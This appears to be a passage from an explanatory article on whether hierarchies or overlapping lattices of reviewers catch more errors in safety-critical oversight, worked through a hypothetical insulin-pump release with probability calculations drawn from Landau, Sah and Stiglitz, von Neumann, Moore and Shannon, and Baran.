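# Lattices and hierarchies of redundant checks in safety-critical oversight

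## Hierarchies and lattices of checks

Safety-critical oversight is the review of products and operations whose failure can injure or kill people. Most manufacturers, regulators and armed forces use several reviewers, because any one reviewer makes mistakes. The reviewers can form a single chain of authority, in which each answers to the person above, or they can overlap, with several examining the same matter without answering to one another. Students of public administration, economists and engineers have long argued over which arrangement catches more errors. Designers of teams of AI agents (systems built on a language model that take actions and exchange messages to carry out a task) now face the same choice.

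A hypothetical company has built an insulin pump and must decide whether to release it. A pump that delivers too much insulin can kill its wearer. Seven people review the design. Four of them are examiners, who separately cover the battery and electronics, the pump mechanism, the dosing software, and the results of a trial on patients. The electronics and mechanism examiners report to a hardware manager, and the software and trial examiners report to a treatment manager. Both managers report to a director, who decides on release. This is a hierarchy, an arrangement in which every reviewer answers to exactly one superior, except the single reviewer at the top. Each of the seven carries out a check, which is a review by a person, body or machine that can approve, stop or report something.

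Now suppose the pump's dosing software has a fault that makes it restart and repeat the last dose when the battery runs low. The software examiner finds one repeated dose in a test log and writes it up. The treatment manager has seen many odd log entries caused by the test bench, assumes this is another, and leaves it out of her summary. The director reads two clean summaries and releases the pump. This is a missed hazard, something dangerous that the checks let through. The opposite error is a false stop, in which the checks block something safe. If the test bench really had caused the log entry, and the director had held the pump back because of it, patients would have kept injecting by hand for months with no gain in safety.

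The company now keeps the same seven people and the same tasks, and changes only who reads what. Every examiner sends each report to the hardware manager, the treatment manager and the director, and these three no longer answer to one another about release. This is a lattice, in which the same matter reaches two or more reviewers by separate routes and none of them can silence the others. The treatment manager can still blame the test bench for the repeated dose, but she cannot keep the report from the hardware manager, who may know that this battery's voltage drops in the cold and may ask what the software does then.

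The lattice has twelve reporting lines, twice as many as the tree, and the director now reads four full reports instead of two summaries. Those reports are full of oddities, most of which are bench faults. The tree also has the advantage that everybody knows who released the pump, and although the treatment manager's filtering lost the warning in this case, on most days it spares the company a false stop. The lattice doesn't help if the first examiner misses an error. Only one examiner checks the dosing software, and if he overlooks the repeated dose, the three senior reviewers who receive his report won't learn of it from the report, however carefully they read.

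### Number of checks, routes and decision rule

When comparing the tree with the lattice, it is easy to confuse the number of checks, the number of separate routes a warning has, and the rule that turns the reviewers' opinions into a decision. The pump company can change any one of these without changing the others.

| Arrangement | Reviewers | Routes for the software examiner's warning | Rule for release |
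|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 7 | 1 | The director decides |
| Tree with a deputy director below the director | 8 | 1 | The director decides |
| Lattice with vetoes | 7 | 3 | All three senior reviewers must approve |
| Lattice with a majority vote | 7 | 3 | Two of the three must approve |
| Lattice with single signatures | 7 | 3 | Any one of the three can approve |

The deputy director adds a check but no new route for the warning to reach the director. Two people must now pass it on instead of one, so unless the deputy checks the logs herself, she only adds another point where the warning can be lost.

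The decision rule matters just as much. Under serial approval, every reviewer must approve, so any one of them can block the release. Under parallel approval, one reviewer's approval is enough. Suppose all three senior reviewers have read about the repeated dose, but only the hardware manager worries about it. Under serial approval, he can keep the pump from being released. Under a majority vote, the other two outvote him. Under parallel approval, the treatment manager can release the pump on her own signature, even though all three routes worked perfectly. If the pump is safe, the ranking of these rules reverses, because serial approval lets one nervous reviewer block it indefinitely.

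The economics paper *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) models the number of judges separately from the rule for combining their judgments. Each of a committee's *n* members judges a project, and the committee accepts it if at least *k* of them approve. Raising *k* while *n* stays fixed makes the committee accept fewer bad projects but also reject more good ones (the next section gives the formula). In the paper's terms, rejecting a good project is a Type-I error and accepting a bad one is a Type-II error, which correspond to the false stop and the missed hazard.

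The model assumes that each member's error rates do not depend on the organisation around them. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) had taken a broader view, in which a system's "architecture" covers how its decision-making units fit together, who gathers what information, and who communicates what to whom. This architecture affects both the errors individuals make and how those errors combine. For example, a treatment manager who knows that two colleagues will read the same report may read it differently.

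Most organisations mix the two forms. A company with a strict tree may allow its trial examiner to write directly to the national regulator. The trial examiner's warnings then have two routes, while those of the other three examiners still have one each. Governments mix the forms on a larger scale, with a hierarchy inside each agency and overlapping mandates between agencies. The legal scholar Michael Doran, in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (2011), notes that more than a dozen US federal agencies share responsibility for food safety. The number of agencies doesn't show how many inspectors, if any, examine a given shipment.

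### Landau's case for overlap

Reformers of government have usually seen such overlap as waste. The political scientist Martin Landau argued against them in "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap", a 1969 article in *Public Administration Review*. He began with an emergency landing he had been through as a passenger. The pilot told him afterwards that something had gone wrong with the rudder and that he had used other features of the aircraft to compensate. Landau concluded that a commercial airliner is reliable because it is very redundant, and he thought the same could hold for a government.

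His opponents were those he called the rationalists of public administration. *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a post on the US defence procurement blog Acquisition Talk, quotes his description of their ideal, an organisation that is "perfectly reliable" because its units are fully compatible and precisely connected, with nothing left undetermined. The post's example is the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System of Robert McNamara, US secretary of defense in the 1960s. According to the post, the system let officials see every weapons project, so that if the Navy and the Air Force were each building a fighter, for example, they could notice and choose one.

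Landau's answer starts from the fact that parts fail. In a process without spares, every step has to work. Acquisition Talk calculates that if each of a hundred steps succeeds 99 per cent of the time, all of them succeed only 36.6 per cent of the time. An organisation can try to perfect every step, but it can also add spares. The mathematician John von Neumann had shown that enough redundancy makes a system more reliable than any of its components, and Landau stressed the corollary that arithmetic increases in redundancy bring geometric increases in reliability.

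Landau's other argument does not depend on that arithmetic. An organisation with the fewest possible parts cannot detect its own errors, because it has nothing to compare its results with. Landau held that a policy becomes an experiment once officials put it into effect, so a sensible government runs several competing strategies at once and keeps them separate. A manager may commit early to a single plan for economy and control, but Landau warned, in a passage that appears in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), that "the economy will be false and the control a ritual". The blog's 2022 post gives the example of rocket launches. The Defense Department was paying over $400 million on average for a launch, and in the blogger's view it could not have known that this was too much until SpaceX showed that a launch to low Earth orbit could cost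 less than $100 million. Similarly, as long as only one examiner tests the dosing software, the pump company has no second result that could reveal a safety error.

The argument about detection applies to checks with little change, but the argument about spares needs more care. Its geometric gains require independence, meaning that one check's failure does not make another's more likely. Doran describes how some legal scholars applied the argument about spares to poverty relief. They expected food stamps and the earned income tax credit to succeed or fail independently, and concluded that Congress makes relief more reliable by keeping both. Their conclusion depends on that expectation being correct. A later section discusses what happens when several checks fail for one shared reason.

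Spare reviewers also differ from spare engines because their effect depends on the decision rule. An aircraft that can fly on one engine is safer with two, because either can do the job. If any reviewer can stop the pump, adding a second makes a missed hazard less likely and a false stop more likely, but if one signature is enough for approval, adding a second reviewer gives a dangerous pump another chance of being approved.

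The view that Landau opposed still guides official practice in Washington, and evidence supports it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, must report every year on programmes that may duplicate one another. GAO's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists 38 new topic areas, 17 of which concern duplication, overlap or fragmentation. It puts the financial benefits of this work since 2011 at about $774.3 billion, a rough estimate that includes savings unrelated to overlap. In one case, 13 agencies have overlapping efforts against consumer scams but no national strategy, and they do not work together to collect data on how common scams are.

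GAO accepts that having several agencies in one field may be appropriate or even beneficial when the task is large or complex, and it criticizes overlap that nobody manages. This puts GAO closer to Landau than the usual contrast suggests. Landau argues that redundancy helps detect errors, but that works only if somebody compares the results, so thirteen agencies that do not pool their figures get little of the benefit. Streamliners also sometimes pay for redundancy on purpose. A reader who replied to the 2022 Acquisition Talk post pointed out that McNamara's analysts backed the nuclear triad of bombers, land-based missiles and submarines because they thought that much assurance was necessary against the Soviet threat.

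What we can expect of an overlap also depends on how it arose. Doran attributes much of the redundancy in US federal programmes to the committee system in Congress. Committees with overlapping jurisdictions each create and protect their own programmes, and Congress usually does not weigh redundancy on its merits. If he is right, much of the overlap that Landau's readers might defend was not designed to catch errors, so its value as a check has to be shown case by case.

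### Duplication and overlap

Landau's title pairs duplication with overlap, but Allan Lerner, a later writer on redundancy in organisations, distinguished them. Duplication means that two parties do the same task, while overlap means that their tasks partly coincide.

The pump company could use either duplication or overlap to close the gap at the bottom of its lattice. For duplication, it would hire a second software examiner to run the same test plan and read the same logs. For overlap, it would ask the electronics examiner to run the pump on a dying battery and record the doses as well as the voltages. The second software examiner would cover all of the dosing software and would probably catch what a tired colleague skipped, but if the test plan never calls for a low battery, both software examiners will miss the fault. The electronics examiner would cover only the interaction between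 battery and software, but this pump's fault lies there, and she would bring different equipment and habits to the check. Landau's airliner is also a case of overlap, because the pilot in his story had no second rudder and steered with features that had other functions.

Later authors have classified redundancy differently. Blanken and Lepore, in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, a paper on military planning, distinguish "true redundancy", "expanded capacity", "portfolio diversification" and "mission overlap". Nowell, Bodkin and Bayoumi (2017), in *Redundancy in Disaster Response Systems*, found four kinds in their field: backup, cross-functionality, duplication and cross-checking. They report that each kind has its own benefits and risks. Of these four, only cross-checking is plainly a check. A spare generator, for example, does not review anyone's decisions, so evidence that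 redundancy helped in a flood may have no bearing on whether a second inspector would have helped.

### Other meanings of "lattice" and "hierarchy"

Management writers know the word "lattice" from W. L. Gore & Associates, the American maker of Gore-Tex fabric. Bill Gore, an engineer who left DuPont to found the firm in 1958, described the idea in a 1976 internal memo, "The Lattice Organization". Freedom, Inc.'s *Kenneth Boulding and Bill Gore on hierarchy's decease and cure* reproduces an extract from the memo, which begins with the observation that two people cooperate relatively well and then discusses what happens as their number grows. Grønning (2016) describes the result as a system of intertwined associates in which no one is anyone's boss. People talk to each other directly, and leaders emerge by merit and by their ability to attract followers. The firm, which has more than 10,000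 employees, does have the equivalent of a chief executive, and in recent times it has chosen that person from among the associates.

None of this requires two people to examine the same thing. A firm could run on Gore's principles with one person testing each product, and a hierarchical nuclear regulator could put every reactor design through two separate reviews. Gore believed that every successful organisation has an informal lattice beneath its official hierarchy, but he was describing how work gets done rather than how errors are found.

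The economists' "hierarchy" is easier to misread, because it looks like any other hierarchy on an organisation chart. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, a higher level evaluates a project only if the level below has approved it, and the organisation accepts only what the highest level approves. A hierarchy of *n* levels therefore accepts a project on the same condition as a committee of *n* members that requires unanimity. It differs mainly in taking less reviewing time, since the upper levels don't evaluate projects that the lower ones have rejected. Sah and Stiglitz contrast it with "polyarchy", in which any one member's approval is enough.

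In their model, then, a hierarchy is serial approval and a polyarchy is parallel approval. In the pump company's tree, the software examiner's objection was only advice, and the treatment manager set it aside. Under the economists' rule, his refusal would have kept the pump off the market whatever his superiors thought. The model implies that a hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy of the same size and skill, but that advantage depends on a veto at every level, which a chain of command lacks if superiors can overrule objections from below.

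## How several reviewers' approvals and vetoes combine

A veto at every level lets fewer hazards through, but it also blocks more safe products. To calculate the size of each effect using simple probability, suppose that three reviewers examine each new pump design, and that each, working alone, would miss 20 per cent of the hazardous designs and block 10 per cent of the safe ones. Every result in this section assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent, and a later section covers what happens when they are not.

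### Three decision rules

Each reviewer misses a share *m* of hazards and blocks a share *f* of safe items. Under serial approval, a hazard gets through *n* reviewers only if all of them miss it. Because their errors are independent, this happens with probability *m*ⁿ. A safe item needs all *n* approvals, which it gets with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the false-stop rate is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With *m* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.1, three reviewers together miss 0.8 per cent of hazards (0.2³) and block 27.1 per cent of safe items (1 − 0.9³).

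Parallel approval swaps the two formulas. A hazard gets through unless all *n* reviewers catch it, so the missed-hazard rate is 1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ, or 48.8 per cent for three reviewers. Only a unanimous refusal blocks a safe item, so the false-stop rate is *f*ⁿ, or 0.1 per cent.

Under a majority vote of three, a hazard gets through if exactly two reviewers miss it, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do. The chance is 3*m*²(1 − *m*) + *m*³, which simplifies to 3*m*² − 2*m*³. The same reasoning gives a false-stop rate of 3*f*² − 2*f*³. For a committee of *n* members that requires *k* approvals, let *p* be the chance that one member approves the item. The chance that exactly *j* members approve is C(*n*, *j*) × *p*ʲ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people from *n*. Adding these terms from *j* = *k* to *j* = *n* gives the chance that the committee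 approves. Setting *p* to 0.2 gives the missed-hazard rate, and setting it to 0.9 gives the share of safe items that pass.

The last two columns below apply the rates to 1,000 designs, of which 50 are hazardous.

| Rule | Missed hazards | False stops | Hazardous designs released (of 50) | Safe designs blocked (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 10% | 10 | 95 |
| Serial approval, three reviewers | 0.8% | 27.1% | 0.4 | 257 |
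| Majority of three | 10.4% | 2.8% | 5.2 | 27 |
| Parallel approval, three reviewers | 48.8% | 0.1% | 24.4 | 1 |

Only the majority vote improves on a single reviewer in both columns, and it keeps improving as the committee grows. With five reviewers, it misses 5.8 per cent of hazards and blocks 0.9 per cent of safe designs. Five reviewers under serial approval would miss almost no hazards but would block 41 per cent of safe designs.

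The majority vote is still not always the best choice. Serial approval keeps 4.8 more hazardous designs off the market than the majority vote does, but blocks 231 more safe ones. It is the better choice if releasing a hazardous pump does more than about 48 times as much harm as blocking a safe one, which is easy to believe of a device that can kill its wearer. Parallel approval is better than the majority vote only if releasing a hazardous pump does less than 1.3 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. The political scientist Larry Heimann later used the same two types of error to analyse NASA's decisions.

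### When a second veto is worth having

Sah and Stiglitz showed in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) that the choice between giving two reviewers vetoes and letting either approve alone matters only when they disagree. In their model, each reviewer judges a project good or bad and reports only that verdict. A reviewer approves a good project with probability *p*₁ and a bad one with a lower probability, *p*₂. Writing *p* for whichever probability applies, a hierarchy (serial approval), which requires both approvals, accepts a project with probability *p*², and a polyarchy (parallel approval), which requires only one, accepts it with probability *p*(2 − *p*).

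The two rules' probabilities of accepting a project differ by 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is the chance of a split decision. Both rules give the same answer when the reviewers agree, so choosing between them means deciding what to do when one reviewer says yes and the other says no. A second veto is worth having if and only if projects with split verdicts lose money on average.

Two of the pump reviewers would disagree on 18 per cent of safe designs and 32 per cent of hazardous ones, which is 171 safe designs and 16 hazardous ones out of the 1,000. Blocking every design they disagree on is worthwhile if a missed hazard is more than about 11 times as bad as a false stop. Whether to block also depends on the reviewers' skill, because better reviewers disagree less often about hazards.

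The choice between serial and parallel approval is simpler when the total gain from good projects equals the total loss from bad ones. Serial approval then does better if a reviewer is more likely to approve a bad project than to reject a good one, and parallel approval does better if the reverse holds. The pump reviewers miss 20 per cent of hazards and block 10 per cent of safe designs, so a design should need two signatures if the gains and losses are equal.

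In the 1984 working paper that preceded *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz judged, with economies in mind, that the conditions favouring polyarchy were the more plausible ones. They also considered a range of projects that includes a few possible disasters, and assumed that the chance of approval falls steadily as a project gets worse. In this model the disasters weaken the case for a double veto, which may surprise a safety engineer. Nearly all reviewers reject an obvious disaster, so a second veto would stop few that the first had missed.

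Safety reviewers cannot assume that worse hazards are easier to see, because a lethal fault may look trivial. The repeated dose in the pump's test log looked like an ordinary bench error. If the worst hazards are no easier to see than mild ones, the model's argument that rare disasters favor polyarchy no longer applies.

In the working paper, reviewers also choose how strict to be. Each sees a project's value with random error and approves the project if the observed value is above a cut-off. Reviewers in a polyarchy typically choose a higher cut-off than those in a hierarchy, because their approval is final and they know that some of the projects reaching them have already been rejected elsewhere. In one worked case, gains and losses are equal and errors are uniformly distributed. If fewer than half of the projects are good, reviewers in the polyarchy set the cut-off so high that no bad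 project passes, and polyarchy earns more than hierarchy.

The 48.8 per cent figure for parallel approval would therefore be too pessimistic if reviewers became stricter because they knew their signature was final. A later section covers the evidence on whether people respond this way.

### How many approvals to require

A committee can require anywhere from one approval to unanimity before it accepts a project. Sah and Stiglitz showed in 1988 that a simple majority is best when members are as likely to approve a bad project as to reject a good one and the stakes are balanced. The best threshold rises when a larger share of projects is bad or when bad projects do more damage. If members make the two errors equally often, the best threshold moves closer to a majority as they become more skilled, because each vote carries more information.

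Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, explains that the best threshold is the smallest number of approvals at which accepting the project has a positive expected value. If five reviewers assess a pump design, and a missed hazard is 100 times as harmful as a false stop, they should release the design only if the chance that it is hazardous is below about 1 per cent. That chance is 3.6 per cent after three approvals and two refusals, and about 0.1 per cent after four approvals and one refusal, so the committee should require at least four approvals.

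Sah also gives a formula that avoids checking each possible vote. It uses three ratios:

- β is the total loss from accepting every bad project, divided by the total gain from accepting every good one. For the pumps it is (0.05 × 100) ÷ 0.95, or 5.26.
- *t* is a member's chance of approving a good project divided by the chance of approving a bad one, here 0.9 ÷ 0.2, or 4.5.
- *r* is a member's chance of rejecting a good project divided by the chance of rejecting a bad one, here 0.1 ÷ 0.8, or 0.125.

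The formula is *K* = (ln β − *n* ln *r*) ÷ ln(*t*/*r*). The best threshold is the smallest whole number above *K*, except in extreme cases, where the committee should accept everything or require unanimity. If *K* is itself a whole number, *K* and *K* + 1 are equally good. For five reviewers, *K* is 3.36, so the best threshold is again four approvals.

For the same pumps, a committee of three reviewers should require all three approvals, a committee of seven should require five, and a committee of nine should require six. A company that adds reviewers therefore becomes too strict if it still requires unanimity, and too lax if it still requires only three approvals.

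### Cost and delay

If a large enough committee with a good threshold makes hardly any errors, the main limit on its size is the reviewing work it requires. In a committee of three, every member reviews every design. Reviewers who work in sequence can stop as soon as the outcome is certain. Under serial approval, a refusal ends the process, so the expected number of reviews is (1 − *p*ⁿ) ÷ (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that a reviewer approves the design and *n* is the number of reviewers. For three reviewers, this is 2.7 for a safe design and 1.2 for a hazardous one. Under parallel approval, the first signature ends the process, and the expected number is 1.1 for a safe design and 2.4 for a hazardous one. If 5 per cent of designs are hazardous, the average design takes 2.6 reviews under serial approval and 1.2 under parallel approval, compared with three in the committee.

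Reviewing in sequence requires fewer reviews but takes longer. If each of three reviewers needs a month, a committee whose members work simultaneously can decide in a month, while every design that passes serial approval takes three months. Parallel approval falls in between, since a second review starts only if the first reviewer refuses. Sah and Stiglitz point out that delay can also make a project less valuable, for example when competitors are racing for a patent.

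Committees lose some of this advantage if their members have to discuss the case. Suppose each of five members needs half an hour to explain what she has found. This takes two and a half hours if everyone listens together. It takes ten hours if each member explains it separately to each of the others, and the time for these separate explanations grows roughly with the square of the committee's size. In the model, members exchange only a yes or a no, which avoids the extra time but leaves out the conversations in which one reviewer might tell another why a log entry looks odd.

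When reviews cost more, smaller committees and shorter chains work better. The best number of approvals to require from a committee also falls, but by less than the number of members. A chain of vetoes has a best length even if reviews are free. If a missed hazard is 100 times as bad as a false stop, the pump company does best with three serial reviewers. A fourth would stop very few more hazardous designs and would block a tenth of the safe designs that the first three had approved. If a missed hazard is 1,000 times as bad, the best number rises only to five, and four would do almost as well.

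For a very long chain, Sah and Stiglitz recommend splitting it into two or more chains, any of which can approve a project. Suppose a company requires eight signatures. With the pump reviewers' error rates, it would block 57 per cent of its safe designs. If it split the same eight reviewers into two chains of four and released a design when either chain approved it, false stops would fall to 12 per cent, while missed hazards would rise from almost nothing to 0.3 per cent. If one missed hazard counts as much as 100 false stops, the company would be much better off.

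### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

Engineers had studied such mixtures of series and parallel connections about thirty years earlier. *The shape of the reliability polynomial* (Dăuş and Jianu, 2019) traces the idea of network reliability to two 1956 papers, one by von Neumann and the other by Edward Moore and Claude Shannon. Both papers address how to build a reliable machine from unreliable components.

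In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1952) proposed running three copies of a machine and taking the majority of their outputs. If each copy is wrong with probability η and the copies fail independently, the majority is wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³, the same formula as for three voting reviewers.

The component that counts the votes can also fail. Von Neumann called it a majority organ and gave it an error probability ε, which raises the total error probability to ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³). Repeating the procedure cannot bring the error below ε. If a secretary at the pump company records the wrong result of the committee's vote 1 per cent of the time, even a committee of perfect reviewers would have a 1 per cent error rate.

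If ε is below one sixth, repeated voting keeps the error stable, at just over 10 per cent when ε is 8 per cent. If ε is one sixth or more, repetition makes the error drift towards one half, where the output is no better than a coin toss. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, compared the difficulty to the old question "Who will watch the watchman", because unreliable parts count the votes, so the machine needs votes on the votes, and so on.

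Von Neumann's first solution triples the network at every step. A process ten steps deep would need about 59,000 components, and he called the method impractical. His second solution, multiplexing, replaces each wire with a large bundle of wires and reads the signal from whether nearly all or very few of them are active. Shannon reports that with majority organs that fail once in 200 operations, multiplexing can reduce the error rate to one in 10²⁰, but it needs 60,000 components for every original one.

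Multiplexing also needs a step that keeps the errors independent, even when components fail at random. Wires that branch from the same component all carry its error, so a vote among them would not detect it. Von Neumann therefore shuffled the wires before each new vote.

Later theorists asked how much redundancy is unavoidable. In *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks*, Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis proved that a reliable network for determining whether the number of ones among its inputs is odd or even needs a redundancy factor that grows logarithmically. Their proof also assumes that components fail independently.

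### The four-reviewer grid

The other 1956 paper, Moore and Shannon's *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays*, showed how to build dependable circuits from enough undependable relays, which are electrically operated switches. If a closed switch stands for an approval, a relay that stays open when it should close represents a false stop, and one that closes when it should stay open represents a missed hazard. Switches wired in series or in parallel then represent serial or parallel approval.

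Drăgoi, Cowell and colleagues report in *How Reliable are Compositions of Series and Parallel Networks Compared with Hammocks?* that Moore and Shannon's method works with arbitrarily poor relays and needs a hundredth to a thousandth of the redundancy that von Neumann's method needs.

Four reviewers can be arranged in two stages of two, so that a design must pass both stages but needs only one approval at each. If each reviewer independently approves a design with probability *p*, it passes one stage with probability 2*p* − *p*² and both with probability (2*p* − *p*²)². The probability of passing both is 0.98 for safe designs, where *p* is 0.9, and 0.13 for hazardous ones, where *p* is 0.2. Compared with a single reviewer, this arrangement reduces false stops from 10 per cent to 2 per cent and missed hazards from 20 per cent to 13 per cent.

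Both error rates fall, even though nobody counts votes. If the second reviewer at each stage looks at a design only when the first has rejected it, a design needs about 2.2 reviews on average, compared with four for a committee of four.

The improvement depends on how good the reviewers are. Apart from 0 and 1, the only approval probability the grid leaves unchanged is *p* = (3 − √5) ÷ 2, or about 0.382, where (2*p* − *p*²)² equals *p*. The grid makes approval more likely above that value and less likely below it. It therefore reduces both errors only if reviewers approve more than 38.2 per cent of safe designs and fewer than 38.2 per cent of hazardous ones. If tired reviewers approve 45 per cent of hazardous designs, the grid approves 49 per cent. If very cautious reviewers approve only 35 per cent of safe designs, the grid approves 33 per cent.

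The company could also arrange its four reviewers as two complete chains, each with a first-stage and a second-stage reviewer, and release a design that passes either chain. For ordinary equipment, duplicating the whole chain is less reliable than duplicating each part. If a machine needs two parts that each work 90 per cent of the time, it works 98.0 per cent of the time when each part is duplicated and 96.4 per cent when the whole machine is duplicated. When each part has its own spare, either first part can work with either second part, so there are four possible working combinations instead of two.

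For reviewers, those extra combinations also give hazards more ways through.

| Four reviewers | Missed hazards | False stops | Both errors fall if *p* for hazards is below, and *p* for safe items above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each stage duplicated | 13.0% | 2.0% | 0.382 |
| Whole chain duplicated | 7.8% | 3.6% | 0.618 |

The engineers' preference for duplicating each part holds when the only failure that matters is a part not working. A pump company that worries more about missed hazards might prefer two separate chains. If each reviewer approves 45 per cent of hazards, the two chains together would approve 36 per cent.

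Moore and Shannon also considered circuits that lie between these two. In their hammock networks, cross-links join neighbouring chains in a pattern like a brick wall. Drăgoi and colleagues compared hammocks of 64 devices with every network of the same size that they could build by repeatedly combining pairs in series and in parallel. The hammocks were more reliable, but some of the simpler networks were almost as reliable and used fewer wires. In an organisation, extra wires would mean more reports that someone has to write and read.

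### The limits of adding reviewers

If the company replaces each reviewer in the four-person grid with another such grid, it has sixteen reviewers, who together miss 5.9 per cent of hazards and block 0.08 per cent of safe designs. Repeating the replacement takes 64 reviewers and reduces missed hazards to 1.3 per cent. Further repetition would bring both error rates as close to zero as desired, a result known as the Moore–Shannon theorem.

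Sah objects that the theorem needs infinitely many components, which to an economist means an infinite cost, and he concludes that it is of little use to organisations. He also attributes the result to the number of components rather than their arrangement. A plain committee also becomes perfect as it grows without limit, provided the required share of approvals lies between its members' approval rates for bad and good projects.

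The pump reviewers' results support his second point. Sixteen of them in an ordinary committee that requires nine approvals would miss 0.15 per cent of hazards and block 0.006 per cent of safe designs, which is far better than sixteen would do in nested grids. The grid does save reviews, and it needs no vote-counter. The objection about cost applies to pursuing perfection, not to the modest gains from three or four reviewers.

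Sah's deeper objection is that people cannot pass on everything they know, and what they do pass on may distort the facts or spread one person's mistake to another. This would be true even if reviewers worked for nothing. The models leave this problem out because every reviewer in them examines the project itself. In the pump company's original tree, the director saw only a summary from which the treatment manager had removed the repeated dose, so ten more directors reading the same summary would not have found it.

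## What happens when a reviewer or a channel is lost or corrupted

The treatment manager lost the warning about the repeated dose by misjudging it, but it could also have been lost if she had been ill that week. Suppose each manager at the pump company is away 10 per cent of the time, independently of the other. In the tree, the software examiner's warning passes only through the treatment manager, so it reaches the director 90 per cent of the time. If the examiner also sends it through the hardware manager, it is lost only when both managers are away (0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent of the time), so the director receives 99 per cent of warnings. If the tree's single route also runs through a deputy director who is away just as often, only 81 per cent arrive.

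Both routes still end at the director. If the director is also out of action 10 per cent of the time, two routes lead to action on 89.1 per cent of warnings, and no number of further routes can raise this above 90 per cent. The director is a single point of failure, a reviewer or channel whose loss alone disables the oversight. To remove this weakness, the company must give a second person the power to stop the release. If both managers report to both people, a warning reaches someone who can act on it 98 per cent of the time. (A later section describes how some religious orders have overseen their own heads.) The software examiner is also a single point of failure, because nobody else would write the warning.

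The effect of a missing reviewer or a lost message depends on what the company does when it hears nothing. If it releases a pump unless someone objects, a lost warning becomes a missed hazard, and nobody notices the loss. If it requires signatures from three senior reviewers, each away 10 per cent of the time, at least one signature is unavailable 27 per cent of the time, and a safe pump is held up. This false stop is visible, so somebody will go looking for the missing reviewer.

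### Baran's networks under attack

Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, worked on a larger version of this problem for the US Air Force. Several hundred communication stations had to stay in contact after a nuclear attack. An enemy could disable a star-shaped network by destroying only its centre. Most real networks were hierarchies, with stars joined into larger stars, and the loss of a few stations could disable those as well. Baran (1964), in *On Distributed Communications*, compared these networks with grids, in which each station is linked to several neighbours.

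He measured survival by the share of stations that escape destruction and stay connected to the largest surviving group. Stations in smaller groups count as lost, even if they can still communicate with each other. He defined redundancy level one as the smallest number of links that can connect all the stations, and level two as twice that number. On this scale, the pump company's tree, with six reporting lines among seven people, has level one, and its lattice, with twelve, has level two.

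Baran simulated attacks on an 18-by-18 grid of 324 stations, varying the probability that each station is destroyed. Links can't save a destroyed station, so he looked at how many of the survivors were cut off from the network. At redundancy level three, hardly any were, even under very heavy attack. Beyond level three or four, he wrote, "further redundancy buys little". A network withstands heavier and heavier attacks until it reaches its limit, then quickly breaks up into disconnected parts, so good performance under moderate losses is a poor guide to how close the limit is.

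With all the stations intact, links could be down about half the time with little effect. Having many links also made the network harder to split by deliberate attack. Baran calculated that an enemy would need 288 weapons, each with an even chance of destroying its target, to have a better than 90 per cent chance of cutting a network in two along a line crossed by 32 links. Nine such weapons would almost certainly destroy the centre of a star network.

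These results require stations that can use any path still open. Baran also tested a more common practice, in which planners choose three separate routes for each pair of stations in advance, and it did much worse. Suppose each route runs through ten relay stations and each station survives with probability 0.8. A whole route survives with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7 per cent, and at least one of the three survives 28.9 per cent of the time. With four fifths of the stations still working, another path may well exist when all three routes fail, but the stations cannot use it. A company whose manual names two people to whom an inspector may report a danger is relying on pre-assigned routes. Letting her report to anyone still at work would be closer to Baran's design.

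Baran noted in an earlier paper, *On Distributed Communications Networks* (1962), that such gains depend on failures being roughly independent. Landau's argument for spares depends on the same condition.

### Overload

Baran's main tests removed stations or links but did not cover how much traffic the remaining stations could carry. People in the middle of an organisation often fail because too much passes through them. Dodds, Watts and Sabel (2003), in *Information exchange and the robustness of organizational networks*, simulated both loss and overload. They began with a hierarchy of about 3,900 members on six levels, in which each boss has five subordinates. In such a hierarchy, if everyone writes to everyone else equally often, about four messages in five must pass through the head.

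The researchers then added informal links, which carry messages but no authority, and tried different ways of placing them. Members sent messages at random, and each person who received one passed it to whichever contact was nearest to its destination in the hierarchy. The researchers measured overload as the share of all messages that the busiest member handled, and resilience as the size of the largest group still connected after they removed members. The table gives the largest organisation that each type can sustain with the same capacity and message rate per person.

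| Type of network | Where the extra links go | Largest size before overload | Staying connected when members are removed from the top down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Anywhere | 1,600 | Among the best |
| Local team | Between people with the same immediate boss | 1,800 | Worst |
| Random interdivisional | Between the main divisions | 2,400 | Among the best |
| Core-periphery | Among the people nearest the top | 5,500 | Second worst |
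| Multiscale | At every level, most densely near the top | 9,300 | Almost as good as random |

Only the multiscale network did well on both tests. It began to disintegrate only after the researchers removed four of the six levels. A core-periphery network could sometimes handle traffic slightly better, but slightly rearranging its links could make it perform much worse. The multiscale network also gained nearly all its advantage from about one extra link per member. A hierarchy already has roughly one link per member, so the total is about two, or level two on Baran's scale.

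A pure hierarchy wins in this model only if nobody needs to exchange messages and nobody fails. All the networks then perform identically, and the hierarchy has the fewest links to pay for. Cross-links also make no difference to overload if people need to talk only to members of their own team. The value of the extra links therefore depends on how often a problem in one team concerns another. The model covers whether messages arrive and not whether the recipient judges them well, so it supports extra routes for warnings without showing that the warnings will lead to better decisions. (Teams of AI agents also lose messages, as a later section reports.)

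### Simon's case for boundaries

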